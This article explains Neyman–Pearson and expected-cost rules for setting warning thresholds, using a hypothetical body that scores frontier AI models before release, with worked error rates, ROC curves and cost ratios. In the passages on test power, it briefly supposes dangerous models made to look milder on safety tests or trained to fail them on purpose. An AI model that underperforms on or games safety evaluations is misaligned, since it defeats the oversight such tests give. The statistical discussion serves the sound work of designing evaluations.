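# Neyman–Pearson and expected-cost rules for setting a warning threshold

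## Background: the two errors a warning can make

A warning threshold is the strength of evidence at which someone responsible for raising an alarm does so. Radar operators, radiologists, weather services and people who test new AI models for dangerous abilities all have one, even if they have never written it down. Because their evidence is rarely conclusive, a low threshold produces many false alarms, a high one misses real dangers, and one in between produces some of both errors.

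Statisticians and engineers have two standard rules for choosing a warning threshold. Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, the person setting the threshold first limits how often false alarms may occur, then catches as many real dangers as that limit allows. Under the expected-cost rule, the threshold depends on how common the danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Given the same evidence, one rule can call for a warning when the other does not, so it matters which rule a warner uses and where its numbers came from.

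### Four outcomes

The vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft on radar. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends the theory to American intelligence agencies for scoring their own predictions. He sets up the problem in the usual way. There is either danger or no danger, and the warner either warns or stays silent. A warning about a real danger is a hit, and silence about a real danger is a miss. A warning when there is no danger is a false alarm. Silence when there is no danger is a correct silence, for which warners seldom get credit.

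The hit rate is the probability of warning when the danger is real. The miss rate is the probability of not warning when the danger is real, so the two sum to one. The false-alarm rate, written α, is the probability of warning when there is no danger. None of these depends on the base rate, which is the probability that the danger is real before anyone has looked at the evidence.

The response is yes or no, but the evidence varies in strength, and evidence of the same strength can occur in both states of the world. Scurich (2022) gives the example of algorithms that score airline passengers for homeland security. However accurate the algorithm, the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap, so sorting passengers into two groups requires choosing a threshold and accepting a trade-off.

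### A review body that scores AI models

Suppose a review body scores each new frontier AI model (a model at the leading edge of capability) once before release, and a warning halts the release. Scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 for safe models and mean 2 for dangerous ones, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. One model in 100 is dangerous. When the body halts a safe model, the developer and its customers bear the loss. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how often real models are dangerous or how well real tests work.

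Let the body warn whenever a score exceeds 1.645. Five per cent of a bell curve with mean 0 lies above that point, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. The same point is 0.355 standard deviations below the mean for dangerous models, and 64% of their curve lies above it, so the hit rate is 64% and the miss rate 36%. Over 10,000 models, the expected results are these:

| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
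|---|---|---|
| Warning | 64 hits | 495 false alarms |
| Silence | 36 misses | 9,405 correct silences |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Of the 559 warnings, 495 (89%) are false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%. People often confuse the two figures. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of safe models that trigger a warning, while the 89% is the fraction of warnings that are false, which is high because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. McClelland gives a milder example, a company drug test with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If 2% of employees use drugs, 1,000 tests produce 19 correct positives and 49 false ones, so an employee who tests positive has only a 28% chance of being a user.

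The base rate also makes the percentage of correct calls a misleading measure of a warner's quality, although it is the most natural one. The review body is right about 95% of the time, while a body that never warned would be right 99%.

The example is harder in one way than most of the cases for which engineers developed the theory. McClelland treats forecasting and detection alike, provided the truth eventually becomes known. A radar operator finds out whether there was an aircraft. But if the review body halts a model and it is never released, perhaps nobody ever learns whether it was dangerous, and nobody can tell the 495 false alarms from the 64 hits.

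### How much a single score is worth

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. For the review body, the likelihood ratio of a score x is the height of the dangerous curve at x divided by the height of the safe curve, which equals exp(2x − 2). A score of 1, where the two curves cross, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds that the danger is real. A score of 1.645 has a likelihood ratio of about 3.6.

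To find the odds that a model is dangerous after a test, multiply the base rate, expressed as odds, by the likelihood ratio. Before the test, the odds are 1 to 99. A score of exactly 1.645 is 3.6 times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, so it raises the odds to 3.6 to 99, a probability of only about 3.5%. Among all models that trigger a warning, 11% are dangerous, because many of them score well above the threshold. For danger to be as likely as not, the score must be 99 times as probable under danger as under safety, which requires a score of about 3.3.

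### Moving the threshold, and improving the test

Raising the threshold cuts the upper tail of both curves. There are fewer false alarms, because fewer safe models score above the line, and there are fewer hits for the same reason. Lowering it adds to both. The review body's options look like this:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Miss rate | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
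| 0 | 50% | 98% | 2% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 16% | 1 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 36% | 3.6 |
| 2.326 | 1% | 37% | 63% | 14 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 84% | 55 |

The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term that also comes from radar) plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the body never warns, to the top right, where it always does. A worthless test gives the diagonal between them, because dangerous and safe models set off its alarm equally often. A better test gives a curve that bows further above the diagonal.

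The slope of the curve is the gain in hit rate per unit of added false-alarm rate. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), which applies signal detection theory to the regulation of AI, sets out the standard result that the slope at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio there. Lowering the threshold slightly raises the hit rate in proportion to the height of the dangerous curve at that point and the false-alarm rate in proportion to the height of the safe curve, and the ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio. This ratio falls as the threshold is lowered, so each further gain in hit rate brings a larger rise in false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold from 2.326 to 1.645 adds 27 percentage points to the hit rate and 4 to the false-alarm rate. Lowering it from 1 to 0 adds 14 points to the hit rate and 34 to the false-alarm rate, which at a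 base rate of one in 100 means halting about 3,400 more safe models per 10,000 models to catch 14 more dangerous ones.

Moving along the curve cannot reduce both errors. Reducing both requires shifting the curve by increasing discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the average score with danger and the average score without it, in standard deviations. Someone who knows only a warner's hit and false-alarm rates can calculate d′ by converting each rate to its position on a standard bell curve and subtracting the second from the first. For the review body, this gives 0.355 − (−1.645) = 2. *Better Decisions through Science*, by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, also distinguishes making a diagnosis more accurate from making sure that detecting the true cases does not produce too many false alarms.

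Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, describes a test too weak to be useful at any threshold. Its false-alarm rate is 1% and its hit rate 2%, and he concludes that the experiment is not worth performing. (With bell curves like the review body's, d′ would be about 0.27.) He lists four remedies. One, tolerating more false alarms, only moves the threshold. The other three, a different experimental design, a more powerful test and more observations, get more hits at the same false-alarm rate.

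Averaging several scores for each model would, in principle, reduce both error rates substantially. With one score and a threshold of 1, halfway between the two means, both error rates are 16%. If the review body could score each model four times, and the errors in the four scores were independent, the average would have half the spread, d′ would double to 4, and the same threshold would bring both error rates down to about 2%. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because four runs of a flawed test share the flaw, and averaging does not remove it.

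Evidence can also get worse without anyone at the review body noticing. Kaivanto traces poor discriminability to imprecise measurement and to gaming by researchers with a stake in the result. Suppose developers learn to make dangerous models look milder on the test, lowering those models' average score from 2 to 1. The false-alarm rate at a threshold of 1.645 is still 5%, because the safe models' scores haven't changed, but the hit rate drops from 64% to 26%.

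Anyone who sees only a record of mistakes will find it hard to tell a poor test from a badly placed threshold. McClelland gives the example of two disasters in the Persian Gulf. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS Stark, whose radar failed to detect them, and 37 sailors died. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He thinks the miss probably made commanders more likely to raise false alarms. This is plausible, and he cites experiments in which people shift their thresholds when the costs of the errors change. But two incidents on two ships cannot establish where anyone's threshold was.

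### Which error comes first

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, consider a test of a hypothesis against an alternative, which can go wrong in two ways. Rejecting the tested hypothesis when it is true is an error of the first kind, and failing to reject it when it is false is an error of the second kind. Many textbooks call these type I and type II errors. In most applications, the tested hypothesis is that there is no effect or event to detect. If the tested hypothesis is "no danger", a false alarm is an error of the first kind, a miss is an error of the second kind, and the hit rate is called the power of the test.

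The mathematics does not require that default. Neyman (1957) defined the tested hypothesis so that the error of the first kind would be the more important one to avoid, and twenty years later he showed that the choice depends on who is judging importance. Suppose a chemical may cause cancer. Its manufacturer most wants to avoid a mistaken verdict that it does, and so tests the hypothesis "not carcinogenic". A prospective user most wants to avoid a mistaken verdict that it does not, and so tests the hypothesis "carcinogenic". Given the same tumour data from mice, the two parties place the strict limit on opposite errors, and each accepts whatever rate results for the other error.

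The swap has large effects in the AI example. A developer would have the review body presume that each model is safe, and a 5% limit on errors of the first kind then puts the threshold at 1.645. Someone who would be harmed by a dangerous model might have the body presume danger, so that the 5% limit applies to misses and the threshold falls to 0.355. The body then catches 95% of dangerous models instead of 64%, but it also halts 36% of safe ones instead of 5%. Under either presumption, the party that chose it has limited the error it considers more serious to 5%.

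Kaivanto follows the common convention for AI regulation, in which a mistaken red light is a type I error and a mistaken green light is a type II error. He also describes the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a strong version of the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public. In statistical terms, this comes close to reversing the convention by making "dangerous" the default, although the statement gives no error rate.

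### Who or what fixes the threshold

The two bell curves determine which combinations of errors the review body can have, but not which combination it should prefer. Neyman considered deriving a rule of action from a measure of success a mathematical problem, but he called what counts as success "a subjective matter, outside of mathematics". Half a century earlier, Neyman and Pearson (1928) had observed in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* that an investigator's reasons for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis can very rarely be put into numbers, and that tests "give no final verdict".

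Neyman and Pearson were writing about an investigator who weighs the two errors for himself, but the review body decides for other people. If it sets the threshold at 1.645, then out of every 10,000 models, developers and customers lose about 495 safe ones, and everyone else is exposed to 36 dangerous ones that the warning misses. The body could choose the threshold by its own judgement, derive it from a legislated limit on false alarms, or calculate it from costs and base rates, if anyone can supply the costs.

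## Fixing a tolerable false-alarm rate

A legislature could settle the review body's threshold just by deciding how often the body may halt a safe model. Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, the body would then have to act on the scores in whatever way gives the highest hit rate within that limit.

### The lemma and its proof

A body can warn when a score is above a line, below a line, inside a band or at either extreme, and many of these rules have the same false-alarm rate. The body doesn't have to compare every rule, because Neyman and Pearson proved in the first of their two 1933 papers that none detects more events, on average, than a threshold on the likelihood ratio with the same false-alarm rate. Statisticians call this result the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

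The lemma applies when the evidence has exactly two possible sources and the probability of each score is known for both. At score x, the safe curve has height s(x) and the dangerous curve has height d(x). If k is chosen so that the rule "warn when d(x)/s(x) is at least k" has a false-alarm rate of exactly α, then by the lemma no rule with a false-alarm rate of α or less has a higher hit rate.

TU Berlin's online course text *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC* explains why with an analogy. Each possible score is an item for sale. Its price is what it adds to the false-alarm rate if the body warns on it, and its value is what it adds to the hit rate. A shopper with a budget of α gets the most value by buying items in descending order of value per unit of price until the money runs out. Value per unit of price is the likelihood ratio, d(x)/s(x), and k is the ratio for the last item bought.

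The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule, L, with any other rule, M, whose false-alarm rate is no higher than L's. The two rules give the same result on scores where both warn or neither does, so they differ only on the set A, where L warns and M does not, and the set B, where M warns and L does not.

1. L has a false-alarm rate of α, and M has α or less. The two rules share the rest of their warnings, so a safe model is at least as likely to score in A as in B.
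2. Every score in A has a likelihood ratio of at least k. A dangerous model is therefore at least k times as likely as a safe one to score in A.
3. Every score in B has a likelihood ratio below k. A dangerous model is therefore at most k times as likely as a safe one to score in B.

Joined together, the steps give a chain:

P(A if dangerous) ≥ k × P(A if safe) ≥ k × P(B if safe) ≥ P(B if dangerous).

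L gains at least as many hits from A as M gains from B, and both rules get the same hits from the scores they share, so L's hit rate is at least as high as M's. The argument doesn't require normal distributions, and x can be one measurement or a hundred. Neyman and Pearson first found the condition using the calculus of variations, then confirmed it by comparing two overlapping regions in a similar way.

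The review body might instead consider a two-sided rule, which warns when a score is unusual in either direction, above 1.96 or below −1.96. This rule has the same 5% false-alarm rate as the likelihood-ratio rule, which warns above 1.645, but its hit rate is only 52%, against 64%. The two rules differ over scores between 1.645 and 1.96, where only the likelihood-ratio rule warns, and scores below −1.96, where only the two-sided rule does. Each of these ranges contains 2.5% of safe models, half the allowed false-alarm rate, but the upper range contains 12% of dangerous models and the lower one only about 0.004%.

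A poorly chosen statistic lowers a test's power at the same false-alarm rate. In 1933, Neyman and Pearson considered how to test whether five measurements from a source with a known average are more spread out than they should be. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the ordinary sample variance misses a doubled spread 49% of the time. The statistic given by their lemma, which measures deviations from the known average, misses it 42% of the time. They thought statisticians had probably often used the variance in such cases, which would have reduced the power of their tests.

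The lemma needs an adjustment when scores are whole numbers. If 3% of safe models score 8 or more and 9% score 7 or more, no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. The full theorem lets the body reach 5% by warning on every score of 8 or more and on a random third of the models that score exactly 7. According to TU Berlin's text, engineers usually accept a nearby rate instead of randomizing.

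### The review body at 5% and at 1%

For the review body, the likelihood ratio, exp(2x − 2), rises steadily with the score, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the score. A 5% false-alarm limit gives a threshold of 1.645 and a 64% hit rate, and a 1% limit gives 2.33 and 37%. Over 10,000 models, moving from 5% to 1% flags 396 fewer safe models and lets 27 more dangerous ones through. By the lemma, each threshold has the highest hit rate for its α. The lemma doesn't determine which α to choose, but either choice implies some view of how the costs of the two errors compare.

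The body did not need to know much about dangerous models to find these thresholds. The figure of 1.645 comes from the safe curve alone, so it would be the same if dangerous models averaged 3 instead of 2. Only the hit rate would change, to 91%. Neyman and Pearson worked through the same bell-curve case and showed that one threshold is best against every alternative with a higher average. They pointed out that even knowing the exact prior probabilities of the different alternatives would not improve the test. This matters for rare dangers, because nobody has a large sample of AI systems that caused catastrophes. A body that knows only that danger pushes scores up can still use the best threshold, but it cannot calculate the hit rate.

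This convenience disappears if danger can shift the evidence in either direction. Suppose some developers train dangerous models to fail the test on purpose and overdo it, so that those models average −2. A threshold of 1.645 catches about one in 8,000 of them. The two-sided rule catches 52% of them and 52% of the dangerous models that tend to score high. No rule is best against both kinds. In such cases Neyman and Pearson had to settle for what they called a "good" region instead of a best one, and they conceded that prior probabilities might then have to influence the choice. The rule therefore avoids prior probabilities without qualification only when all the dangers affect the evidence in the same way.

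### Neyman and Pearson's own reasons

Neyman and Pearson's first 1933 paper opens with an old disagreement between two French mathematicians. Joseph Bertrand had asked whether a tight group of stars was a physical system or a chance alignment, and doubted that a test could answer such questions reliably. Émile Borel thought a test could work if the investigator chose the right feature to measure. Neyman and Pearson agreed with Bertrand about the single group of stars, and were inclined to think that no test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true.

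Neyman and Pearson proposed looking instead for rules to govern behaviour, chosen so that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". Their example, like the review body's rule, is to calculate a quantity from the observations and reject the hypothesis if it exceeds a fixed value. An investigator who follows the rule learns nothing certain about the case at hand, but may be able to prove that he will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times.

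Neyman and Pearson also wanted to keep prior probabilities out of the calculation. They acknowledged that these sometimes have exact values, as in certain problems in Mendelian genetics, but in general they doubted the value of combining them with the probability of the evidence. They thought an investigator with vague grounds for favouring one hypothesis should consider them in the final judgement, but they saw no way to include such grounds in the test. In *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori* (1933), they asked what a statistician could usefully say that no change in the prior probabilities would alter. In a footnote, they wrote that the cost of errors is most evident in the routine inspection of mass-produced goods, where mistakes waste effort or money.

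Neyman and Pearson wrote little about how to choose α. They recalled a problem that Laplace had studied, the number of judges' votes that a court should require for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one, they wrote, depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals, and on current ethical views of punishment. Mathematics can show how to control and minimise the two risks, but they left the investigator to decide how to balance them. Setting a warning threshold with the Neyman–Pearson rule therefore still starts with a value judgement, the choice of α.

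### Radar

Radar is the standard application. A receiver must decide many times a second whether an echo is a target or noise, and the engineer rarely knows the prior probability that a target is present. The engineer therefore fixes a maximum false-alarm probability and sets the threshold from the statistics of the noise. However, the background varies because rain and sea return their own echoes, called clutter. Modern receivers use constant-false-alarm-rate detection, which adjusts the threshold as the clutter changes to keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level.

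MathWorks' *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing*, documentation for a commercial signal-processing package, calculates a threshold for a limit of one false alarm in 1,000. The user then checks the threshold by generating a million samples of pure noise and counting how many exceed it. The count is 995, well within the range that chance would produce around the expected 1,000. This is an easy check because the simulated noise follows the same bell curve that the formula assumes, which real clutter may not.

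Radar engineers also limit α because, according to TU Berlin, too many false alarms overload the tracker, which follows targets from one scan to the next. They can therefore base α on the tracker's capacity. An AI review body could similarly derive a limit from the number of halted models its staff could investigate. However, a limit of one in 1,000 would put its threshold at 3.09, where it catches only 14% of dangerous models. Radar can often use a strict limit because it can scan the same aircraft again and combine several pulses to improve detection, whereas the review body scores each model only once.

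### What the rule does without

The Neyman–Pearson rule is appealing for a danger that has never happened because it requires neither a base rate nor a figure for the harm of a miss. For an AI catastrophe, the base rate would have to come from argument instead of a record of past cases. People who disagree about both numbers by factors of a thousand could still agree that the review body should halt no more than one safe model in twenty, and they would then agree on the threshold too.

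The body can also announce the rule before it sees any scores. According to Neyman, he and Pearson were inspired partly by Borel's insistence that the investigator choose the criterion before examining the results. One benefit for a warning body is trust. A developer whose model scores 1.8 can see that the threshold was already set at 1.645, and nobody can accuse the body of moving it to catch a disfavoured company or spare a powerful one.

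Finally, an outsider can audit the limit on harmless cases, which are plentiful for most dangers, while real catastrophes are rare or absent. If the limit is 5%, an auditor who gives the body 100 models known to be safe should see about five warnings. A sample of that size gives only a rough check, because if the true false-alarm rate were 10%, twice the limit, there would still be a 6% chance of five warnings or fewer. Still, nobody could make a comparable check on an estimate of the cost of human extinction.

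An audit of this kind checks whether the false-alarm rate is within the limit, but not whether the hit rate is as high as that limit allows. A body that ignored the scores and halted one model in twenty at random would pass with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but its hit rate would also be 5%. To check the hit rate, the auditor needs dangerous cases or realistic imitations of them.

### A guarantee for the long run

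The 5% limit applies to the rate of false alarms over many decisions. A body that watches for catastrophes may only ever issue three warnings, so critics can fairly question whether a long-run rate is relevant to any one of them.

The statistician R. A. Fisher pressed a version of this objection from the 1940s onwards, in a dispute that Rubin (2020) reconstructs in *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?*. Fisher thought Neyman and Pearson's method suitable for a factory, where an inspector who tests 100 light bulbs from a batch of 10,000 knows what the batch is, what the test is and what repeating it would mean. He thought it unsuitable for scientific research, because a researcher does not know which population a sample came from, or which conditions would have to stay the same for a second experiment to count as a repetition.

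Egon Pearson himself objected to applying a fixed error limit automatically in one-off investigations. Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, quotes a 1947 paper in which he contrasted routine decisions with "an isolated investigation of considerable importance". Pearson wrote that a practical man, told what would happen if he repeated the isolated investigation many times, will answer that nobody is going to repeat it. His example compared two kinds of armour-piercing naval shell. Two out of twelve shells of one kind failed to go through the plate, and five out of eight of the other. The probability of so large a difference by chance was 5.2% by one calculation and 2.5% by another, so with an automatic 5% limit the verdict would depend on which of two respectable methods was used. Pearson thought that no responsible statistician would follow an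 automatic rule in such a case, and that either result would raise considerable doubt about whether the two kinds were equally good.

Pearson and Neyman disagreed, at least in emphasis, about the rule named after them. When Fisher attacked the idea of tests as "inductive behaviour", Pearson replied that this was "Professor Neyman's field rather than mine".

There are two replies to the objection, and they support different things. One is that a false-alarm rate describes how easily a procedure goes wrong, which is worth knowing even for a single use. Spanos (2013) argues that the essential feature of the long run is that a procedure is repeatable in principle, not that it is actually repeated over time. Mayo compares a test result to an examination mark. A pass at 65% is less reassuring if students who know only a fifth of the material very often get 65% on the same paper. That frequency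 affects how to interpret this student's mark, even if nobody sits the paper twice. By the same reasoning, there is good reason to take a warning more seriously when the test behind it seldom goes off for safe models.

This is persuasive as far as it goes, but a fixed threshold is a crude way to report the strength of the evidence from a single result. Under a procedure with a 5% false-alarm rate, the review body issues the same warning for a score of 1.7 as for a score of 4, although the likelihood ratios are about 4 and 400. If one model in 100 is dangerous, the probability of danger is about 4% after a score of 1.7 and about 80% after a score of 4. A body that rarely warns has good reason to publish the score with each warning.

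Neyman replied that the repetitions need not resemble one another. Someone who applies many tests to unrelated questions has a real average error rate, even if he never runs the same test twice. His arithmetic is sound. If an agency warns about AI models with a 5% false-alarm limit, dams with a 1% limit and disease outbreaks with a 2% limit, and it assesses 1,000 harmless cases of each kind, it should expect 50, 10 and 20 false alarms. That is 80 in 3,000, or 2.7%, and the total does not depend on the three kinds of case having anything in common.

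Rubin does not think this answers Fisher. He argues that scientists want to know the error rate of a specific test of a specific hypothesis, whereas their colleague's average describes the colleague. Someone deciding whether to obey a particular warning likewise needs the error rate for that warning. But the average does matter to a warning body's funder, and perhaps to a legislature, because they have to judge the body as well as its latest warning. They should still ask for the figures by subject, because an agency could hide a run of false AI alarms behind thousands of correct decisions not to warn about dams.

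Both replies work better for false alarms than for misses. After a false alarm, the agency and the public can usually carry on and benefit from the rule's long-run average performance. At a base rate of one in 100 and a miss rate of 36%, the review body misses a dangerous model about once in 280 reviews, or once every 14 years on average if it reviews 20 models a year. If a single miss is irreparable, there is no long run afterwards in which catching the other 64% of dangerous models could make up for it.

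### The unit of a false-alarm rate

The review body's 5% false-alarm rate applies to each review of a safe model. If the body reviews 20 safe models in a year and its errors are independent, the chance that it halts none of them is 0.95^20, or 36%, so it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that year. (This equals its hit rate only by coincidence.) A minister who took "5%" to mean one false alarm every twenty years would expect far too few.

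The minister could insist on 5% per year. The body would then have to cut the rate per review to about 0.26%, and it would pay for this in hits:

| Limit on false alarms | Threshold | Hit rate | Chance of at least one false alarm in 20 safe reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per review | 1.645 | 64% | 64% |
| 1% per review | 2.33 | 37% | 18% |
| 5% per 20 reviews | 2.80 | 21% | 5% |

The top and bottom rows both have "a 5% false-alarm rate", but in different units. The choice of unit matters more here than the choice between 5% and 1%, and is easier to overlook.

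If the reviews share a flaw, false alarms come in clusters. In the extreme case, a fault in the test affects either all 20 safe models or none. The average is still one false alarm a year, but most years have none, and about one year in twenty the body halts all 20 models. Running several tests on each model also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will flag about 40% of safe models at least once. A monitor that checks a model in use every minute, set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 checks, will produce about 1.4 a day.

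A low false-alarm rate per time window can still produce frequent warnings. Xu and Sankar (2026), in the preprint *Evidence of Absence*, describe a system that uses microphones on a car's roof to detect vehicles hidden behind buildings at blind junctions and warns the driver. They chose the threshold by the Neyman–Pearson rule, with a limit on the false-alarm rate per time window, setting it on some recordings and testing it on others. On hazard-free recordings, limits of 1%, 2% and 5% led to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour, so even the strictest limit gave about one a minute. The alarms are this frequent because the system analyses sound every tenth of a second, or 36,000 times an hour.

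The rates are uncertain because Xu and Sankar had only 0.103 hours of hazard-free sound, about six minutes, so a single false alarm counts as nearly ten an hour. The rate of 107 an hour at the 2% limit comes from 11 actual alarms, and its 95% interval runs from 19 to 214. The study is good evidence that the unit matters, but weak evidence about how often a finished product would disturb a driver. Others who set warning thresholds could convert α into alarms per hour, as Xu and Sankar did, because a person who has to live with the warnings can judge "one a minute" but probably not "2% of windows".

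### Knowing what harmless cases look like

The Neyman–Pearson rule doesn't require a base rate, but it does require knowing how the evidence is distributed when there is no danger. The light-bulb inspector knows this because the factory has made millions of bulbs. The review body knows less about this because its safe models are newer and less familiar, and each generation differs from the last.

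Suppose models become more capable in general, and the average safe model now scores 0.5 instead of 0. If the threshold stays at 1.645, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 13%. At a threshold of 2.33 it rises from 1% to 3.4%, and at 3.09 from 0.1% to 0.5%. The proportional error is larger for stricter limits because they depend on the far end of the safe curve, where there is least data.

Radar systems solve this by recalibrating continually, and the body could do the same by setting its threshold from recent scores. That works if most recent models are safe and the only concern is drift in the test. But if a whole generation of models became dangerous and every score rose by 2, the threshold would also rise by 2, and the body would still halt one model in twenty.

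A milder version of the problem arises when a few dangerous models get into the body's calibration set. This is hard to prevent if people count a model as safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. With a 5% limit, the effect is small. If one model in 100 in the set is dangerous, the threshold rises from 1.645 to about 1.70. With a limit of one in 1,000, the same contamination raises the threshold from 3.09 to about 3.46 and cuts the hit rate from 14% to 7%.

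When Xu and Sankar set the threshold on recordings from four junctions and applied it at a fifth, the system gave 97 false alarms an hour, against 107 in the original test, and its hit rate was 86% instead of 88%. But the part of the system that recognises the sound of a vehicle had already learned from all five junctions. When they retrained it without the fifth, false alarms rose to 282 an hour and the hit rate fell to 76%. On recordings from a moving car, whose own noise drowned much of the signal, the rule with a 2% limit caught only 29% of the hidden vehicles. The method for setting the threshold transferred to a new place better than the detector did, and a warning body that moves to a new kind of AI system faces the harder problem of transferring the detector.

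### The share of warnings that are false

Someone who receives a warning wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the limit on false alarms does not settle that: at 5%, 89% of the review body's warnings are false. The general formula needs the base rate, which the Neyman–Pearson rule leaves out:

share of warnings that are false = α(1 − b) / [α(1 − b) + hb],

where b is the base rate and h the hit rate. The top line is the proportion of all reviews that end in a false alarm, and the bottom line adds the proportion that end in a hit. For the review body's test, the share varies like this:

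| Base rate | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 19% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 73% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 96% | 88% |

The body keeps to the same false-alarm limit all the way down each column, but its warnings go from mostly useful to almost always wrong. A developer and a safety campaigner who agree on α but disagree about the base rate will therefore disagree about whether to believe the next warning, at the moment when they need to act.

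Tightening the limit makes a larger share of warnings true, but the review body then misses more dangerous models. With one model in 100 dangerous, it would have to lower α to about 0.19%, a threshold of 2.9, before half its warnings were true, and it would then miss 82% of the dangerous models. A better test would ease this tradeoff, but with the current one the body must choose between issuing mostly false warnings and missing most dangerous models. Nearly eight false alarms for each hit may be acceptable if a halt delays a developer by two weeks and a miss leads to thousands of deaths. That would be too many if the two harms were closer in size, but the 5% limit would be the same in both cases.

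## Minimising expected cost

Under the expected-cost rule, the review body starts from the harm that each mistake does rather than from a limit on false alarms. It assigns a cost to each of the four outcomes, combines these costs with the base rate, and chooses the threshold with the lowest average cost. The result is a threshold k on the likelihood ratio, as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and the two rules differ only in how the body sets k.

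### Deriving the threshold

Let M be the cost of a miss, H the cost of a hit, F the cost of a false alarm and Q the cost of a correct silence. All four must be in the same unit, which can be money, lives or anything else. Assume that a miss costs more than a hit and a false alarm costs more than a correct silence. Let p be the probability of danger that the body assigns after seeing a model's score.

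1. If the body warns, it pays H with probability p and F otherwise, so the expected cost is pH + (1 − p)F.
2. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pM + (1 − p)Q.
3. Warning is therefore the cheaper choice when p(M − H) is greater than (1 − p)(F − Q). The left side is what a warning can be expected to save, and the right side is what it can be expected to waste.
4. Rearranged, this means warning when the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), are at least 1/R, where R = (M − H)/(F − Q) is the cost ratio.
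5. The odds after the test are the base rate expressed as odds, b/(1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Substituting them into step 4 gives the rule:

warn when the likelihood ratio is at least [(1 − b)/b] ÷ R.

The threshold is the odds against danger divided by the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. If one model in 100 is dangerous and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 99/1,000, or 0.099. Among all rules that use the same scores, choosing the response with the lower expected cost at each score also gives the lowest average cost over all reviews, because that average is a weighted sum of the expected costs at each score.

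Step 4 also gives a rule that doesn't use the likelihood ratio, which is to warn whenever the probability of danger is at least 1/(1 + R). If the two errors are equally bad, the body warns at 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it warns at about 0.1%. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the choice with mammograms. In its example, a radiologist who lowers the threshold for acting from a 5% to a 2% probability of cancer finds 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but wrongly flags 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20. By the formula, the 5% threshold minimises expected cost if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 2% threshold does so if it is 49 times as bad.

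Swets and his co-authors credit the formula to a 1954 paper on signal detection by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Their version adds the benefit of a correct decision to the cost of the corresponding error, which is equivalent to subtracting the cost of the correct decision. This version counts the same harm twice if a user enters an averted disaster as the benefit of a hit and the same disaster as the cost of a miss. That mistake doubles the cost ratio and would lower the review body's threshold by about 0.35.

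### The point on the ROC curve

Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point costs the body 0.01 × (1 − b)(F − Q) per review on average, and raising the hit rate by one point saves it 0.01 × b(M − H). The two changes cancel out if the hit rate rises by [(1 − b)/b] ÷ R points for each extra point of false alarms. Combinations of false-alarm rate and hit rate with the same average cost therefore lie on a straight line with that slope, and lines further up and to the left have a lower average cost. The body minimises its average cost at the point where the best of these lines just touches the ROC curve. The line and the curve have the same slope there, and the slope of the curve is the likelihood ratio, so this is the same answer as before.

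At a cost ratio of 1,000, the line is almost flat, with a slope of 0.099. It touches the curve near the top, where the body accepts up to ten more percentage points of false alarms for one more percentage point of hits. If the errors are equally bad, the line is almost vertical, with a slope of 99. It touches the curve near the bottom left corner, at a threshold of 3.3, where the body halts about one safe model in 2,000 and catches only 10% of the dangerous ones. Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, the body instead draws a vertical line at the false-alarm limit and chooses the point where it crosses the curve, whatever the slope there.

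### The review body at a cost ratio of 1,000

A likelihood ratio of 0.099 corresponds to a score of −0.16, which is below the average for safe models. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit, a miss as 1,000 and correct decisions as nothing, the body's options compare as follows:

| Policy | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms per 10,000 models | Misses per 10,000 models | Average cost per review |
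|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost rule (threshold −0.16) | 56% | 98% | 5,565 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| 5% cap (threshold 1.645) | 5% | 64% | 495 | 36 | 3.66 |
| Always warn | 100% | 100% | 9,900 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Never warn | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 | 10 |

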